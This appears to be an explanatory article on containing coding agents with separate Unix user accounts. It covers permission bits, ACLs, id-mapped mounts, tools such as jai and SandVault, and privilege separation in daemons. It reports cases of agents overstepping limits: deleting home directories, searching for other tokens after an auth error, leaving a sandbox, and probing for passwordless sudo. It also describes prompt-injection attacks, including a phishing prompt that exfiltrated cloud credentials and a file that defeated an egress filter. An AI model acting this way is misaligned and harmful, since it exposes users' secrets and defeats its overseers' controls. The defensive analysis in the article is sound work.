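# Separate Unix user accounts as a baseline for containing coding agents

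## What a coding agent can reach, and what a boundary must stop

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands to carry out programming tasks. Two examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer normally starts the agent from a terminal under their own login, which gives it every permission the developer has. Unix-like systems have long let developers avoid this by running a program under a separate user account, an identity that the operating system attaches to processes and files as a number called the UID. How much protection this gives depends on what the agent could otherwise reach and what is likely to go wrong.

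### How an agent comes to run commands

The model only produces text, including requests to open files or run commands. A program on the developer's machine, which Anthropic and others call the harness, carries out each request and returns the result to the model. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a developer types "fix the failing tests", and the agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. It can chain dozens of such steps without further input. The guide says that Claude can do anything the developer can do from the command line.

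The kernel, the core of the operating system, decides whether a process (a running program) may access a file, another process or a network connection. The process makes each request through a system call, which the Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* defines as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. The kernel then checks the process's user and group IDs, which a new process inherits as copies from its parent, according to the manual's *credentials(7)*. So when the developer's shell starts the harness, the harness starts a test runner, and the test runner starts a script from a downloaded package, all four run with the developer's user ID. The kernel can't determine from that ID whether the developer or a model chose a command.

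Root is the account with UID 0, and the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* explains that its processes traditionally bypass all of the kernel's permission checks. An agent that a developer starts in the ordinary way does not run as root, so it normally cannot overwrite the operating system. But a developer can reinstall an operating system in an afternoon, while most of the files that are hard to replace are in the home directory, where the agent has full rights.

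jai's *Security Model*, which documents a small Linux sandboxing tool from Stanford University, lists what a process can read when it runs as the user: SSH keys (which log in to other machines), API tokens (which authorise requests to online services), browser data and credential files. Cloud credentials belong on the list too, and so does every other project on the disk. If the agent can also talk to the developer's graphical session, it may be able to see the clipboard and send keystrokes to other windows.

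An agent that can read a key in a local file may also be able to use it to act on other systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes entries from the company's internal log of agents' misdeeds. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote code repository. In another, an agent tried to run migrations against a production database. Once an agent holds a credential that permits such actions, limiting its access to local files can't undo the damage.

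### Where the risk comes from, and what there is to protect

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* identifies three sources of risk. The first is user misuse, where someone directs the agent, maliciously or carelessly, to do something harmful, such as running a destructive command they do not understand. The second is model misbehaviour, where the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. The third is outside attackers, who work through the tools, files and network connections the agent uses. They may attack the harness with conventional exploits or use prompt injection, which is text that reaches the model as data or as a pasted request and steers it into unwanted actions.

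A boundary on the developer's own machine helps less against misuse by the developer than against model misbehaviour or outside attack. A developer who intends harm can switch the boundary off or do the harm without an agent, so it helps against misuse only when the cause is carelessness. The other two threats justify the effort. Their source often matters less than the result, because a credential that never enters the agent's environment cannot leak from it in either case.

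The word "sandbox" can refer to three different kinds of protection. Integrity means protecting files from being changed or deleted, and confidentiality means protecting them from being read. The third kind limits network access, usually through egress control, which restricts the outside destinations a process may reach.

A product can supply one of these without the others, as jai does. In its "casual" mode, the agent works on a copy-on-write view of the home directory, so its changes and deletions are stored separately and the original files stay intact. The agent can do real damage only to the project directory, which the developer has opened to it. But it can read nearly everything the developer can. A default list hides some sensitive paths, though the documentation warns that nobody can list every sensitive file and that an editor's backup copy of a hidden file may remain visible.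 jai also sets no limits on the network in any mode, so a token in an unlisted file is as exposed as it would be with no sandbox.

The three protections also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs limits on both files and network, since an agent with open network access could send out SSH keys. Conversely, Anthropic's documentation warns that an agent free to alter system files could use them to gain network access. Even with both limits, according to Anthropic's guide to isolation, any permitted network route can leak whatever the agent can read, and an agent with write access to a project can damage that project. The guide adds that with a remotely hosted model, every file the agent reads goes to the model's provider, even if the agent is sandboxed. Of the three protections, only a limit on reading affects what the provider receives.

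### Why approval prompts are not enough

Claude Code launched with a different defence. It could read files freely, but it asked the developer for permission before writing a file, running a command or using the network. This defence relies on the developer reading each request carefully, but Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of the prompts and paid less attention the more of them they saw. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the approval rate at 97%.

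Most commands an agent proposes are harmless, and even an attentive reader would approve those, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. An experiment that Anthropic describes alongside the newer figure is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

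The result should be discounted somewhat because the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at stake, and Anthropic published it while promoting a replacement for the prompts. But developers guarding their own machines could catch three times the share of dangerous commands that the testers caught and still let through more than half.

Many developers also remove the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. About 5% of active command-line users had a standing rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a script can do whatever a shell command can.

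The replacement, called auto mode, has a second model review the agent's actions and block those it judges dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment, far more than the testers did. When Anthropic tried an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the reviewer missed 17% of them. That is a small sample, but no reviewer of this kind, human or machine, catches everything.

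Prompts and reviewers are also limited because they only decide whether a command runs. Once it runs, it has all the rights of the account it runs under, and only a boundary in or beneath the operating system can change those rights. Anthropic later added a built-in sandbox to Claude Code, which made many of the prompts unnecessary.

### The phishing exercise of February 2026

Judgement can fail even when nobody clicks carelessly through prompts. Anthropic reports that a researcher on its internal red team (a group that attacks its own organisation to find weaknesses) sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary collaboration and asked them to run a supplied prompt in Claude Code. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but its setup steps told the agent to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address.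 Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs.

All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the figure measures how reliably one well-made prompt worked, not how often this kind of phishing succeeds. This limitation hardly matters when designing a boundary, since an attacker needs only one good prompt and one trusting employee.

The model did not detect a problem because Anthropic's model-level defences compare an action with what the user asked for, and here the user had pasted the request. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. It concluded that only defences in the environment could have stopped the action. That may now be slightly too strong, because by August 2026 auto mode had a category of actions, including sending secrets to outside addresses, that its reviewer is meant to refuse even at the user's request. But the reviewer still has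 to recognise that an action falls into that category.

A limit on reading would have stopped the theft at the first step. A separate user account provides that limit if the credential file's permissions shut other accounts out and nobody has copied the credentials into the agent's own account for convenience. The second condition is harder to maintain, because an agent that deploys software to the cloud needs some credential to do it. Egress control would have stopped the theft at the last step by refusing the connection to an unfamiliar address. Integrity protection would not have helped, because the agent neither changed nor deleted a file.

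Egress control can also fail, as a second case from Anthropic shows. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work, ran inside a virtual machine whose network rules allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's working folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list. Restricting which files Claude could read would not have helped, because the user had given it those files to work on. Anthropic responded with a stricter filter that accepts only requests with the session's own token.

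### Three levels of threat

How strong a boundary needs to be depends on the threat, and the mildest threat is an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex at OpenAI, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that the model had tried to change the variable that holds the home directory's location to a temporary folder, and had then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Most of the cases involved full access and no sandbox. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called such errors extremely rare and promised further safeguards.

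A month later Claude deleted 700 GB of the developer Sebastien Guillemot's data, including a week's work. Claude was testing a script meant to clean up safely after other agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

Even a crude boundary works against accidents, provided that it is turned on, because an agent that makes a mistake isn't looking for a way around the boundary. If a faulty command tries to delete files in a place where the agent's account has no right to delete them, the kernel blocks the command.

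An agent steered by injected text is a harder case, because a person has chosen the target. The attacker may know where developers usually keep their keys and which network destinations their tools must be able to reach. How often such text succeeds depends heavily on how it arrives. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, attackers' instructions reached the agent through web pages and tool results. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with automatic review. These rates are far below the 24 successes in 25 attempts when the user pasted the text. This suggests that, at least with the best-defended models, developers are at greater risk from text that a plausible colleague gets them to paste than from a malicious web page.

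The most demanding threat is an agent that actively looks for a way out, even if it has no hostile goal. Anthropic describes an agent that met an authentication error during a task and, without asking, began to search environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic has also seen Claude models "helpfully" leave a sandbox to finish the job they had been given. More capable models make fewer obvious errors, but they are better at finding routes that nobody thought to close. Because such an agent keeps trying other routes after a refusal, one forgotten permission can be enough for it to escape. jai does not claim to stop this kind of agent. Its documentation says the tool is no defence against a determined adversary with local access, and recommends a container or a virtual machine where an escape would have severe consequences. Injected text can also turn the second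 kind of threat into the third by telling the agent to find a way past the boundary.

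## How a separate user account limits an agent

When an agent runs under a separate account, the kernel decides what it may do by comparing numeric IDs. Every file has an owner ID and a group ID, every process has user and group IDs, and fixed rules determine which combinations allow access. Neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning affects these checks. The weak point is the permissions, which somebody has to set correctly and keep correct.

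In this example, a developer on a Linux machine has the account alice, with UID 1000. She has created a second account, agent, with UID 1001, and starts her coding agent under it. Each account has a private group, and both belong to a shared group called dev. Four paths on the machine show how the rules work.

| Path | Contents | Owner | Group | Mode | What agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
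| `/home/alice` | alice's home directory | alice | alice | 750 | nothing |
| `/home/alice/.aws/credentials` | cloud credentials | alice | alice | 600 | nothing |
| `/srv/app` | the shared project | alice | dev | 2770 | list, create, delete |
| `/etc/passwd` | the system's list of accounts | root | root | 644 | read |

A file's mode is a number that encodes its permission bits. Its last three digits apply to the owner, the group and everyone else, and each digit is a sum of 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. So 750 gives the owner all three permissions, the group read and execute, and everyone else none. On a directory, read permission allows listing the names in it, write permission allows adding, renaming or removing entries, and execute permission, also called search permission, allows passing through to something inside. The leading 2 in 2770 affects only newly created files and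 directories.

### How the kernel checks a path

The phishing prompt in Anthropic's exercise instructed Claude to read the user's Amazon credentials. If the agent on alice's machine receives the same prompt and tries to open `/home/alice/.aws/credentials`, the kernel resolves the path one name at a time. According to the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)*, the agent needs search permission on each directory before the kernel looks up the next name there. The top-level directory and `/home` normally grant this permission to everyone. Looking up `.aws` requires search permission on `/home/alice`. The agent does not own that directory or belong to alice's private group, so the last digit of the directory's mode, 750, applies. That digit is 0, which grants no permissions, so the kernel returns "Permission denied" without reaching the credentials file.

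If alice had relaxed her home directory to 755, and `.aws` were equally open, the kernel would go on to check the permissions of the file itself. It uses the owner's bits if the process's effective user ID (normally the same as its UID) matches the owner's, the group's bits if one of the process's groups matches the file's group, and the remaining bits otherwise. It applies only one set, so a group member whom the group bits refuse can't fall back on the bits for everyone else. For the agent, the last digit of 600 applies, so the kernel refuses access again.

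The mode of alice's home directory matters more than the mode of any one file in it, because a restrictive mode also protects the files she forgot about. Programs usually create files that everyone can read, so under a 755 home directory the agent could read her notes and the source code of her other projects. McEachen & Co.'s *Your AI Agent Has Read Access to Every File on Your Computer* reports a similar surprise, in which macOS let an agent reach personal files even though it ran under its own account, without administrator rights, on a dedicated Mac Mini. In Illuminated Computing's *My Claude Code Setup* (2026), a developer who has run Claude under its own account for months keeps his home directory at 700.

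The agent can read `/etc/passwd`, which has mode 644. Because the agent isn't root or in root's group, the last digit applies, and it allows reading but not writing. On a modern system the file no longer holds passwords, and ordinary programs need it to turn user IDs into names. But the agent can also read every other world-readable file outside the home directories. If a system configuration file with mode 644 contains a database password, both `agent` and `alice` can read it.

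In `/srv/app`, the middle digit applies because the agent user belongs to the dev group, and a 7 allows everything, so the separate account protects very little there. Deleting or renaming a file requires write permission on its directory, whatever the file's own mode. If alice keeps a `.env` file there (the usual place for a project's passwords and API keys) and gives it mode 600, the agent can't read it but can delete or replace it. She could set the directory's sticky bit, which according to *inode(7)* lets only the file's owner, the directory's owner and privileged processes rename or delete a file. The agent would then have trouble editing alice's other files too, since many editors save a file by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one.

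None of these checks restrains root, so a separate account doesn't contain an agent that can become root through `sudo`, the usual command for running something with root's rights. In *Sandbox Coding Agents with a Separate User Account*, joshtronic reports watching the agent test whether it had passwordless `sudo` "on numerous occasions". The account should therefore stay out of any group that may use `sudo`.

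Owner, group and everyone else are sometimes too coarse. An access control list, or ACL, adds entries for particular users and groups. Gruenbacher (2002), in *acl(5)*, gives the order in which the system goes through them:

1. If the process's user owns the file, the owner entry decides.
2. Otherwise, if an entry names the process's user, that entry decides, within the limits of an extra entry called the mask.
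3. Otherwise, if any of the process's groups matches the file's group or a named group, access requires one matching entry that contains the requested permissions, again within the mask.
4. Otherwise the entry for everyone else decides.

Suppose alice wants to share a project inside her home directory. She can add an ACL entry to `/home/alice` that gives agent only search permission. The agent can then reach the project but can't list the home directory. It can still open a file there if it knows the name and the file's own permissions allow it, and many tools keep their settings under well-known names. Because the home directory no longer blocks the agent's access to everything inside it, protection now depends on the mode of each file.

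On a file whose ACL has a mask, the middle digit of the mode shows the mask instead of the group's own rights. If alice runs `chmod 600` on such a file, she clears all permissions from the mask, which cancels every named entry, including any she had given agent. This is the safer way to fail, but it is puzzling when a shared file stops working. The only hint in an ordinary listing is a plus sign after the permissions.

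### Signals, debuggers and environment variables

The same IDs protect alice's running programs. One process can stop or terminate another by sending it a signal, but unless the sender is privileged, its real or effective user ID must equal the target's real or saved user ID (*kill(2)*). The agent's processes all have user ID 1001, while alice's editor and browser have 1000, so the agent can't terminate her programs. Alice can't terminate the agent's processes from her account either. If the agent leaves a runaway process behind, her `kill` command fails, and she has to send the signal as root or as the agent user.

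Debuggers use the ptrace system call to read and change the memory of other processes. According to *ptrace(2)*, the kernel allows this only if the caller's user ID matches the target's real, effective and saved user IDs and the group IDs match in the same way, or if the caller holds a special privilege. The kernel applies the same check to several files under `/proc`, where Linux exposes details of running processes. One of these files holds a process's environment variables, where developers often put API tokens. An agent with UID 1001 therefore cannot read the tokens in alice's other terminal windows, as it could if it ran as alice.

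On Linux systems with the Yama security module, people who use only one account have a milder protection: by default, a process can attach a debugger only to its own descendants. Yama doesn't restrict reading another process's environment, which requires only the weaker read check, so an agent that shares alice's UID can still read the tokens.

### Sharing a project between two accounts

Keeping the agent out of alice's files takes one `chmod`. Letting both accounts work in the same directory is where people lose patience.

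Suppose the agent creates `parser.py` in `/srv/app`. According to *inode(7)*, the new file's owner is the user ID of the process that created it, which is 1001. Its group would normally be that process's group, agent's private group, and alice would count as "everyone else" in her own project. The setgid bit, the 2 at the front of 2770, prevents this by making new files take the directory's group, here dev. New subdirectories inherit both the group and the bit, according to GNU's documentation, so the same rule applies throughout the tree.

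New files now have the right group, but their permissions may still prevent group members from editing them. A program that creates a file specifies a mode, usually 666, and the kernel clears any bits that are set in the process's umask. With the typical umask of 022, 666 becomes 644 (*umask(2)*), so alice, as a member of dev, can read `parser.py` but can't edit it. With a umask of 002, the mode becomes 664 and she can edit it. Directories usually start from 777, so under 022 a subdirectory that the agent creates gets mode 755. Alice can't add or remove files in it, which means she can't delete a build directory full of the agent's output. The agent is restricted in the same way from changing what alice creates under her own umask of 022, so both accounts need a umask of 002.

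Each process has a umask, which its child processes inherit. A program can change its umask or create files with narrower permissions than the umask allows. A umask set in a shell's start-up file does not affect programs started outside that shell. In Claude Code 2.0.69 on macOS, files written by the built-in editing tool did not follow the umask, and a developer who relied on the umask had to fix permissions by hand.

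A default ACL on the directory is more reliable, because the kernel copies it to each new file and ignores the umask. If alice gives `/srv/app` a default entry that lets the dev group read, write and search, the whole group can write to any file the agent creates with the usual requested mode of 666. A program that requests 600 still gets a private file, because the requested mode limits the ACL's mask. According to *acl(5)*, `mv` also preserves a file's existing ACL, so a file that alice moves into the project keeps its old permissions, whereas a plain copy gets the new ones.

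Since version 2.35.2, Git has refused to work in a repository whose top-level directory belongs to another user. It gives an error about "dubious ownership", which Atlassian's *Git command returns fatal error* traces to a 2022 security fix. A repository's configuration and hooks can make Git run commands, so a user who just entered someone else's directory could end up running that person's code. Git now won't even parse the configuration of such a repository without an exception, according to a passage from Git's documentation in the Psychoinformatics knowledge base. The commit message calls the fix "obviously incompatible with the concept of shared repositories", so Git accepts exceptions through the `safe.directory` setting, which works only in the user's or the system's configuration, not the repository's.

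On alice's machine, the agent gets this error the first time it runs `git status`, because alice owns `/srv/app`. Adding an exception to the agent user's own Git configuration fixes it. Alice gets no error, because Git checks only who owns the directory, not who else can write to it. Perhaps she should get one, since the agent can write to the repository's hooks and configuration.

Instead of sharing a directory, each account can have its own clone of the repository and exchange commits through Git. The Illuminated Computing developer does this on one machine. Many of Claude's repositories have an extra remote that points to his own account over SSH. Claude's SSH key has a password, and he does the pushing and pulling himself. This is essential because an agent that could log in to his account on its own would have access to everything the separate account was meant to withhold. With two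 clones, the developer doesn't have to repair mixed file ownership and can review a commit before merging it, but he no longer sees each edit in his own editor as the agent makes it.

### Id-mapped mounts

Most of these difficulties arise because the disk records a single owner for each file. The abstract of *Idmapped Mounts*, a 2021 Linux Plumbers Conference talk, calls ownership a global property because changing a file's owner changes it for all users. Linux 5.12 addressed this by introducing id-mapped mounts. Mounting makes a directory tree available at a path, and the same tree can be mounted at several paths. On an id-mapped mount, the kernel translates user and group IDs for access through that path without affecting access through the others.

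The manual page for the system call that creates these mounts, *mount_setattr(2)*, gives the sample mapping "1000 1001 1", which happens to use the same two user IDs as alice's machine. It maps user ID 1000 to 1001, and the final 1 limits the mapping to that single pair. Suppose alice moves the project to `/home/alice/app`, and root mounts it a second time at `/home/agent/app`, so that files owned by 1000 on the disk appear to be owned by 1001 through the mount.

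The Linux kernel documentation describes an equivalent case, a portable home directory whose owner has UID 1000 on one computer and 1125 on another. When the agent creates a file in alice's project through the mount, the kernel maps the caller's ID from 1001 to 1000 and writes 1000 to the disk. When the agent lists the file, the kernel reads 1000 from the disk, translates it to 1001 and reports agent as the owner. Alice uses the ordinary path, where no translation happens, so the kernel reports her as the owner.

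Each account appears as the owner on its own path, so alice no longer needs the shared group, setgid bit or default ACL from the previous arrangement. A umask of 022 does no harm, because it removes write permission only from the group and others. Git's ownership check passes on both paths. Alice's home directory can stay at 750 without a special ACL entry, because the agent's path runs through `/home/agent`, and going up one level from the mount leads there rather than into alice's files.

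Creating an ID-mapped mount requires root's privileges, specifically the CAP_SYS_ADMIN capability, and a file system that supports the feature. *mount_setattr(2)* lists ext4, XFS and Btrfs as supporting it, but not NFS, the network file system on which many universities and companies keep home directories. Project files owned by a third user, such as build output owned by root, appear to belong to a placeholder user, and the agent gets only the permissions those files grant to other users. The mount has become easy to create. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Idmapped mounts*, version 2.39 of util-linux, the package that supplies the ordinary `mount` command, added an option for it.

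With an id-mapped mount, the agent account appears as the owner of everything alice owns in the project. The kernel therefore applies the owner permissions, and the agent can read even a `.env` file with mode 600. Alice can't keep a project file private by changing its mode, as she could with a shared group, so any secret the agent should not see has to be stored outside the project.

### Published set-ups

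Developers have published several ways to run an agent under its own account. Most turn off permission prompts and rely on the account to restrict the agent instead. The set-ups differ mainly in how they give that account access to the project.

agent-as-unix-user is a small command-line tool for Linux, and its description in PyPI's *A⁴U²* lists every command it runs. To create an agent account, it makes a user and a group, adds the developer to that group, and gives the agent's home directory mode 2770 with a default ACL for the group. This is the setgid arrangement from alice's `/srv/app`, applied to the agent's home. The developer can edit whatever the agent makes with ordinary permissions, while the developer's own home stays closed. Individual folders from it can appear inside the agent's home, read-only or writable, when the developer asks for that.

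The tool starts commands as the agent through a small setuid program that only members of the group can run. The program drops the developer's groups, switches to the agent's IDs and clears the environment except for the language and terminal settings. Otherwise, the agent could inherit a token from the developer's shell, which the account boundary can't prevent. The developer needs root access once to create the account, but not for daily use.

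According to the tool's PyPI page, anything the user has installed in their own home directory, as many programming tools are, has to be installed again for the agent. The tool's developer regards this inconvenience as partly an advantage, because if both accounts used the same writable copy, a malicious agent could alter a program and wait for the user to run it. The tool doesn't filter network traffic by default, but the page includes firewall rules that apply only to the agent's UID.

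SandVault does a similar job on macOS. According to Code of Honor's *sandvault*, it runs the agent in a limited user account and restricts it further with Apple's `sandbox-exec`. To make the two-clone approach convenient, it can clone a Git repository into the agent's account and set up the connection so that the developer gets the agent's commits with `git fetch`. Its developer had first tried Docker, Podman and full virtual machines, and wanted something native with less overhead.

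The second layer, a sandbox, conflicted with Apple's build tools. Those tools use sandboxing internally, and macOS doesn't allow one sandbox inside another. Code of Honor's *Sandboxing all the way down* reports that `swift build` and `xcodebuild` failed until the developer found workarounds. A plain user account doesn't have this problem, because the kernel applies account permissions to every process and programs have always had to work within them.

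Mike McQuaid, a maintainer of the Homebrew package manager, chose SandVault as "the nicest middle ground". In Code of Honor's *Mike McQuaid on SandVault and git worktrees*, he dismisses code theft as a concern because his code is open source. A developer with a private codebase can't dismiss it so easily, because the agent must be able to read the project even though the separate account keeps it away from the rest of the disk.

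Mac users can also set this up without a dedicated tool. In a recipe that uses only the system's own ACLs, the developer creates a standard user called "claude" and adds two inheritable entries to the project directory, one for each account, so that both can access new files regardless of which one creates them. An entry on the directories above the project lets claude pass through them and do nothing else, the same permission that alice gave agent on her home directory. A `sudo` rule lets the developer run commands as claude without a password but does not let claude run commands as the developer. To revoke access, the developer has to remove the same ACL entries from every file. The developer behind this recipe first tried group permissions with a umask of 002 and found them less reliable.

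The evidence for these set-ups is mostly their users' experience, and none of the write-ups includes a test against a determined attacker. The Illuminated Computing developer calls his a good trade-off after months of use. His set-up also limits more than file access, since Claude has its own database users without administrator rights and asks him when something needs `sudo`. He names Docker containers as the biggest annoyance, because he won't give the account the access that Docker normally requires. ApostropheCMS's *How to be more productive with Claude Code, part 1* describes choosing Unix permissions by elimination. Its author rejected Claude Code's built-in sandbox because it restricted writing to certain folders but allowed reading everywhere he had not individually excluded, and because it left credentials in environment variables visible.

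### jai's strict mode

Stanford's jai can run an agent under a separate account without requiring the user to set file permissions by hand. In strict mode, according to jai's *Modes*, the agent runs as an unprivileged system user, also named jai, with an empty home directory. An id-mapped mount shows the project directory at its usual path and makes the agent appear to own the files there, while the user still owns them on disk. In casual mode, the agent runs as the user.

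Strict mode also uses namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a process its own view of files, other processes or the network. The agent gets a read-only view of the rest of the system, a private temporary directory, and a process list that shows only its own processes. With an ordinary second account, the agent could still list alice's processes on most systems, though it couldn't signal or trace them. jai also hides the runtime directory, where many of the user's background services have their sockets (the endpoints programs use to communicate).

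A developer can run jai in a weaker mode than intended. Running `jai codex` without naming a jail selects casual mode, in which the agent can read most of the developer's files. Naming a jail selects strict mode, but only if the jai system user exists. Without that user, jai falls back to bare mode, which also has an empty home directory but runs the agent under the developer's UID, so the agent can read any file outside the home directory that the developer can read. Users with home directories on NFS also have to use bare mode. Anyone who relies on confidentiality should check which user the agent is running as.

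Jai's creators say that even in strict mode, an agent can read world-readable files elsewhere on the system, fully control any directory the developer grants, and use the network. They consider the exposure of world-readable files inherent to isolation by UID without a full container. According to the jai manual, a jailed program can also keep using files that were already open when it started, and sharing a service's socket can defeat the isolation entirely. The manual gives the example of Emacs, which runs any Lisp code that arrives over its socket, outside the jail and with the user's rights. The creators' advice to use a container or a virtual machine instead also applies to code from unknown sources and to systems where several users must not reach each other's data.

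The tool itself can prevent some of these problems. Its manual shows how to make a project's `.git` directory read-only, so that the agent can edit the source but can't change the repository's hooks or configuration. The tool can't hide a `.env` file in the project, because its option for hiding individual files works only in casual mode, and there only on the copy-on-write view of the home directory. The project directory stays directly readable and writable, so in either mode the developer has to keep secrets outside the directories that the agent is given.

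### Why one developer gave the account up

Patrick McCanna, in *Keeping secrets from Claude Code*, recommended a dedicated account because Claude Code read `.env` files without being asked. His setup creates a user called `claude`, gives each `.env` file mode 600 and starts the agent with `sudo -u claude`. He reasoned that a clever prompt was a more likely danger than a kernel exploit, and that file permissions apply regardless of the prompt.

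The recipe also contains a mistake that illustrates the difficulty. "For extra certainty", it offers a further command meant to deny access to the claude group, but the command sets the file to mode 640. Compared with 600, that mode only adds read access for the file's group. This is harmless if the group contains only alice, but it exposes the file to the agent account if agent ever joins the group.

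A week later, McCanna withdrew the advice. In *A better way to limit Claude Code (and other coding agents!) access*, he instead recommended bubblewrap, a small Linux tool that starts a command inside namespaces with only chosen files visible. He gave three reasons, not all of which concern user accounts.

McCanna's strongest complaint is about usability. He expected users to fight with file permissions constantly, and wrote that "Security dies on usability hills." An id-mapped mount solves the permissions problem for a shared project, and jai sets one up without requiring the user to set any ACLs. For secrets outside the project, one command can protect them by setting the home directory to mode 700. But McCanna was mainly worried about `.env` files inside the project, and an id-mapped mount leaves those more exposed because the agent appears as their owner.

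Bubblewrap doesn't solve that problem either. McCanna's command covers three `.env` files with empty ones, and he notes in his instructions that the user has to know each file's exact path. A fourth file with a different name stays readable, so alice has to remember the name of every secret file, just as she has to remember its mode when she relies on permission bits.

He was right that a separate account doesn't restrict network access. An agent with UID 1001 can connect wherever alice can unless she adds firewall rules for that UID. But the bubblewrap command he published for running Claude Code includes `--share-net`, which gives the agent the host's network connection, because Claude has to reach Anthropic's servers. His simpler demonstration cuts off the network, so a coding agent that uses a remote model couldn't work in it. Both the account and his replacement for it need a separate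 filter to limit where data can go.

A separate user account doesn't need Docker. The remaining reason, that Docker may take too much effort for someone who only wants to run a command safely, therefore doesn't apply to user accounts.

Flexibility, which McCanna mentions only in passing, may be the main reason to prefer bubblewrap here. His sandboxed agent keeps alice's UID, so she owns every file it creates, she can make each installed tool visible to it with one line, and no files have to be shared between two accounts. The drawback is that confidentiality then depends entirely on the list of visible files. If alice exposes one directory too many, the agent can read everything in it that she can, whereas an agent with its own UID would still need permission to read each file.

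## Privilege separation in Unix daemons

Daemons, the background programs that answer requests from a network or from other programs, posed much the same problem decades before coding agents did. A mail or login server needs strong rights for a few tasks but spends most of its time processing input from strangers. Developers responded with privilege separation, splitting a program so that most of its code runs under an identity with few rights.

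### From Sendmail to qmail and Postfix

Sendmail, by far the most popular mail server on the Internet in the mid-1990s, ran entirely as root, including the code that read strangers' messages. The operating system's built-in protections therefore couldn't catch any of Sendmail's mistakes, as Bernstein points out in *The qmail security guarantee*.

In 2003, Mark Dowd discovered a flaw in the Sendmail code that extracts an address from a message header. Extracting an address requires no special rights, but this code ran as root, so an attacker could take over the machine by sending it an email (Bernstein 2007, *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*). Bernstein counted fourteen Sendmail security holes in 1996 and 1997, though he is hardly neutral, because he wrote the competing program qmail. Safari Books Online's *Postfix Security* agrees that running with privilege most of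 the time made many of Sendmail's problems worse, but it is also a guide to a competitor.

Bernstein's program, qmail, divides the work among small programs that run under different accounts.

| Program | Job | Account |
|---|---|---|
| `qmail-smtpd` | receives mail from the network | qmaild |
| `qmail-send` | manages the queue | qmails |
| `qmail-rspawn`, `qmail-remote` | send mail to other machines | qmailr |
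| `qmail-lspawn` | starts local deliveries | root |
| `qmail-local` | delivers to one user | that user |

`qmail-smtpd` receives a message for alice, and `qmail-queue` adds it to the queue. `qmail-queue` is the only setuid program in the package, meaning it runs with its owner's identity no matter who starts it. `qmail-send` then passes the delivery to `qmail-lspawn`, which uses its root privileges to start `qmail-local` with alice's UID.

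Switching to alice's UID also saved Bernstein a good deal of code. Users can leave delivery instructions in a file in their home directory, including programs to run when mail arrives. Sendmail had its own code to check whether a user was allowed to read such a file and to track whose program it was running. Bernstein had once noticed that Sendmail occasionally ran his program under somebody else's UID. qmail's delivery program already runs as the user, so qmail can rely on the kernel's ordinary checks instead of its own.

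Postfix, which Wietse Venema wrote around the same time, has a master daemon that runs as root and starts the others. According to Postfix's *UNPRIVILEGED README*, a daemon can open sensitive files, such as encryption keys and database passwords, while it still has root's rights. All but four of the daemons then permanently give up those rights before handling any request, so an attacker who later takes over one of them can't use it to open those files again. The four exceptions keep the ability to switch to a user's identity because they deliver mail or run commands for particular users. An intruder coming from the network has to break through several programs to reach the local delivery programs, according to Postfix documentation from 1999.

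Postfix can also run with a master daemon that never has root privileges, but according to the README, this weakens the system. Without root, Postfix can't switch to a recipient's UID, so a command in a user's forwarding file would run as the `postfix` account, and that user could take control of the mail system. Some component needs root privileges to start other components with fewer privileges. On alice's machine, that component is `sudo`, or whatever else starts her agent under UID 1001.

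Splitting a program into several processes achieves little if they all share a UID. fanf (2006) argued that Postfix has this problem because its unprivileged parts run under a single account, which puts them inside the same security boundary and lets them attack each other through the debugging call ptrace. The point about ptrace is probably too strong. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) explains that the operating system marks a process that has given up root so that only root may trace it. But the `postfix` account also owns the mail queue, so a compromised daemon can tamper with messages that other daemons will handle. Postfix can confine most daemons to the queue directories, though this is off by default according to Linuxtopia's copy of the documentation, and it wouldn't protect the queue itself.

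Coding agents have the same limitation. If alice runs agents for two clients under one `agent` account, each agent can read and change the other client's files.

### How OpenSSH divides a login

Mail handling is fairly easy to split between programs because messages can wait in a queue from one program to the next. A login is harder to split because it is one continuous session that begins with a stranger and ends with a user's full rights. OpenSSH is widely used to log in to remote machines over the encrypted SSH protocol. Its server, sshd, needs root's rights throughout the connection to use the machine's private key, create terminals and start a shell under the user's UID. Originally, the root process that did this also parsed everything a stranger sent before logging in.

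Provos and colleagues divided this process in two. When alice logs in from her laptop, their version of sshd works as follows:

1. sshd accepts the connection and creates a process to handle it. This process, the monitor, keeps root's rights.
2. The monitor creates a child process. The child makes an empty directory its root directory, which cuts it off from every other file on the disk, and then switches to a UID and group ID that nothing else uses.
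3. The child handles all the network traffic. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request over a private socket. Each request includes a number that identifies its type.
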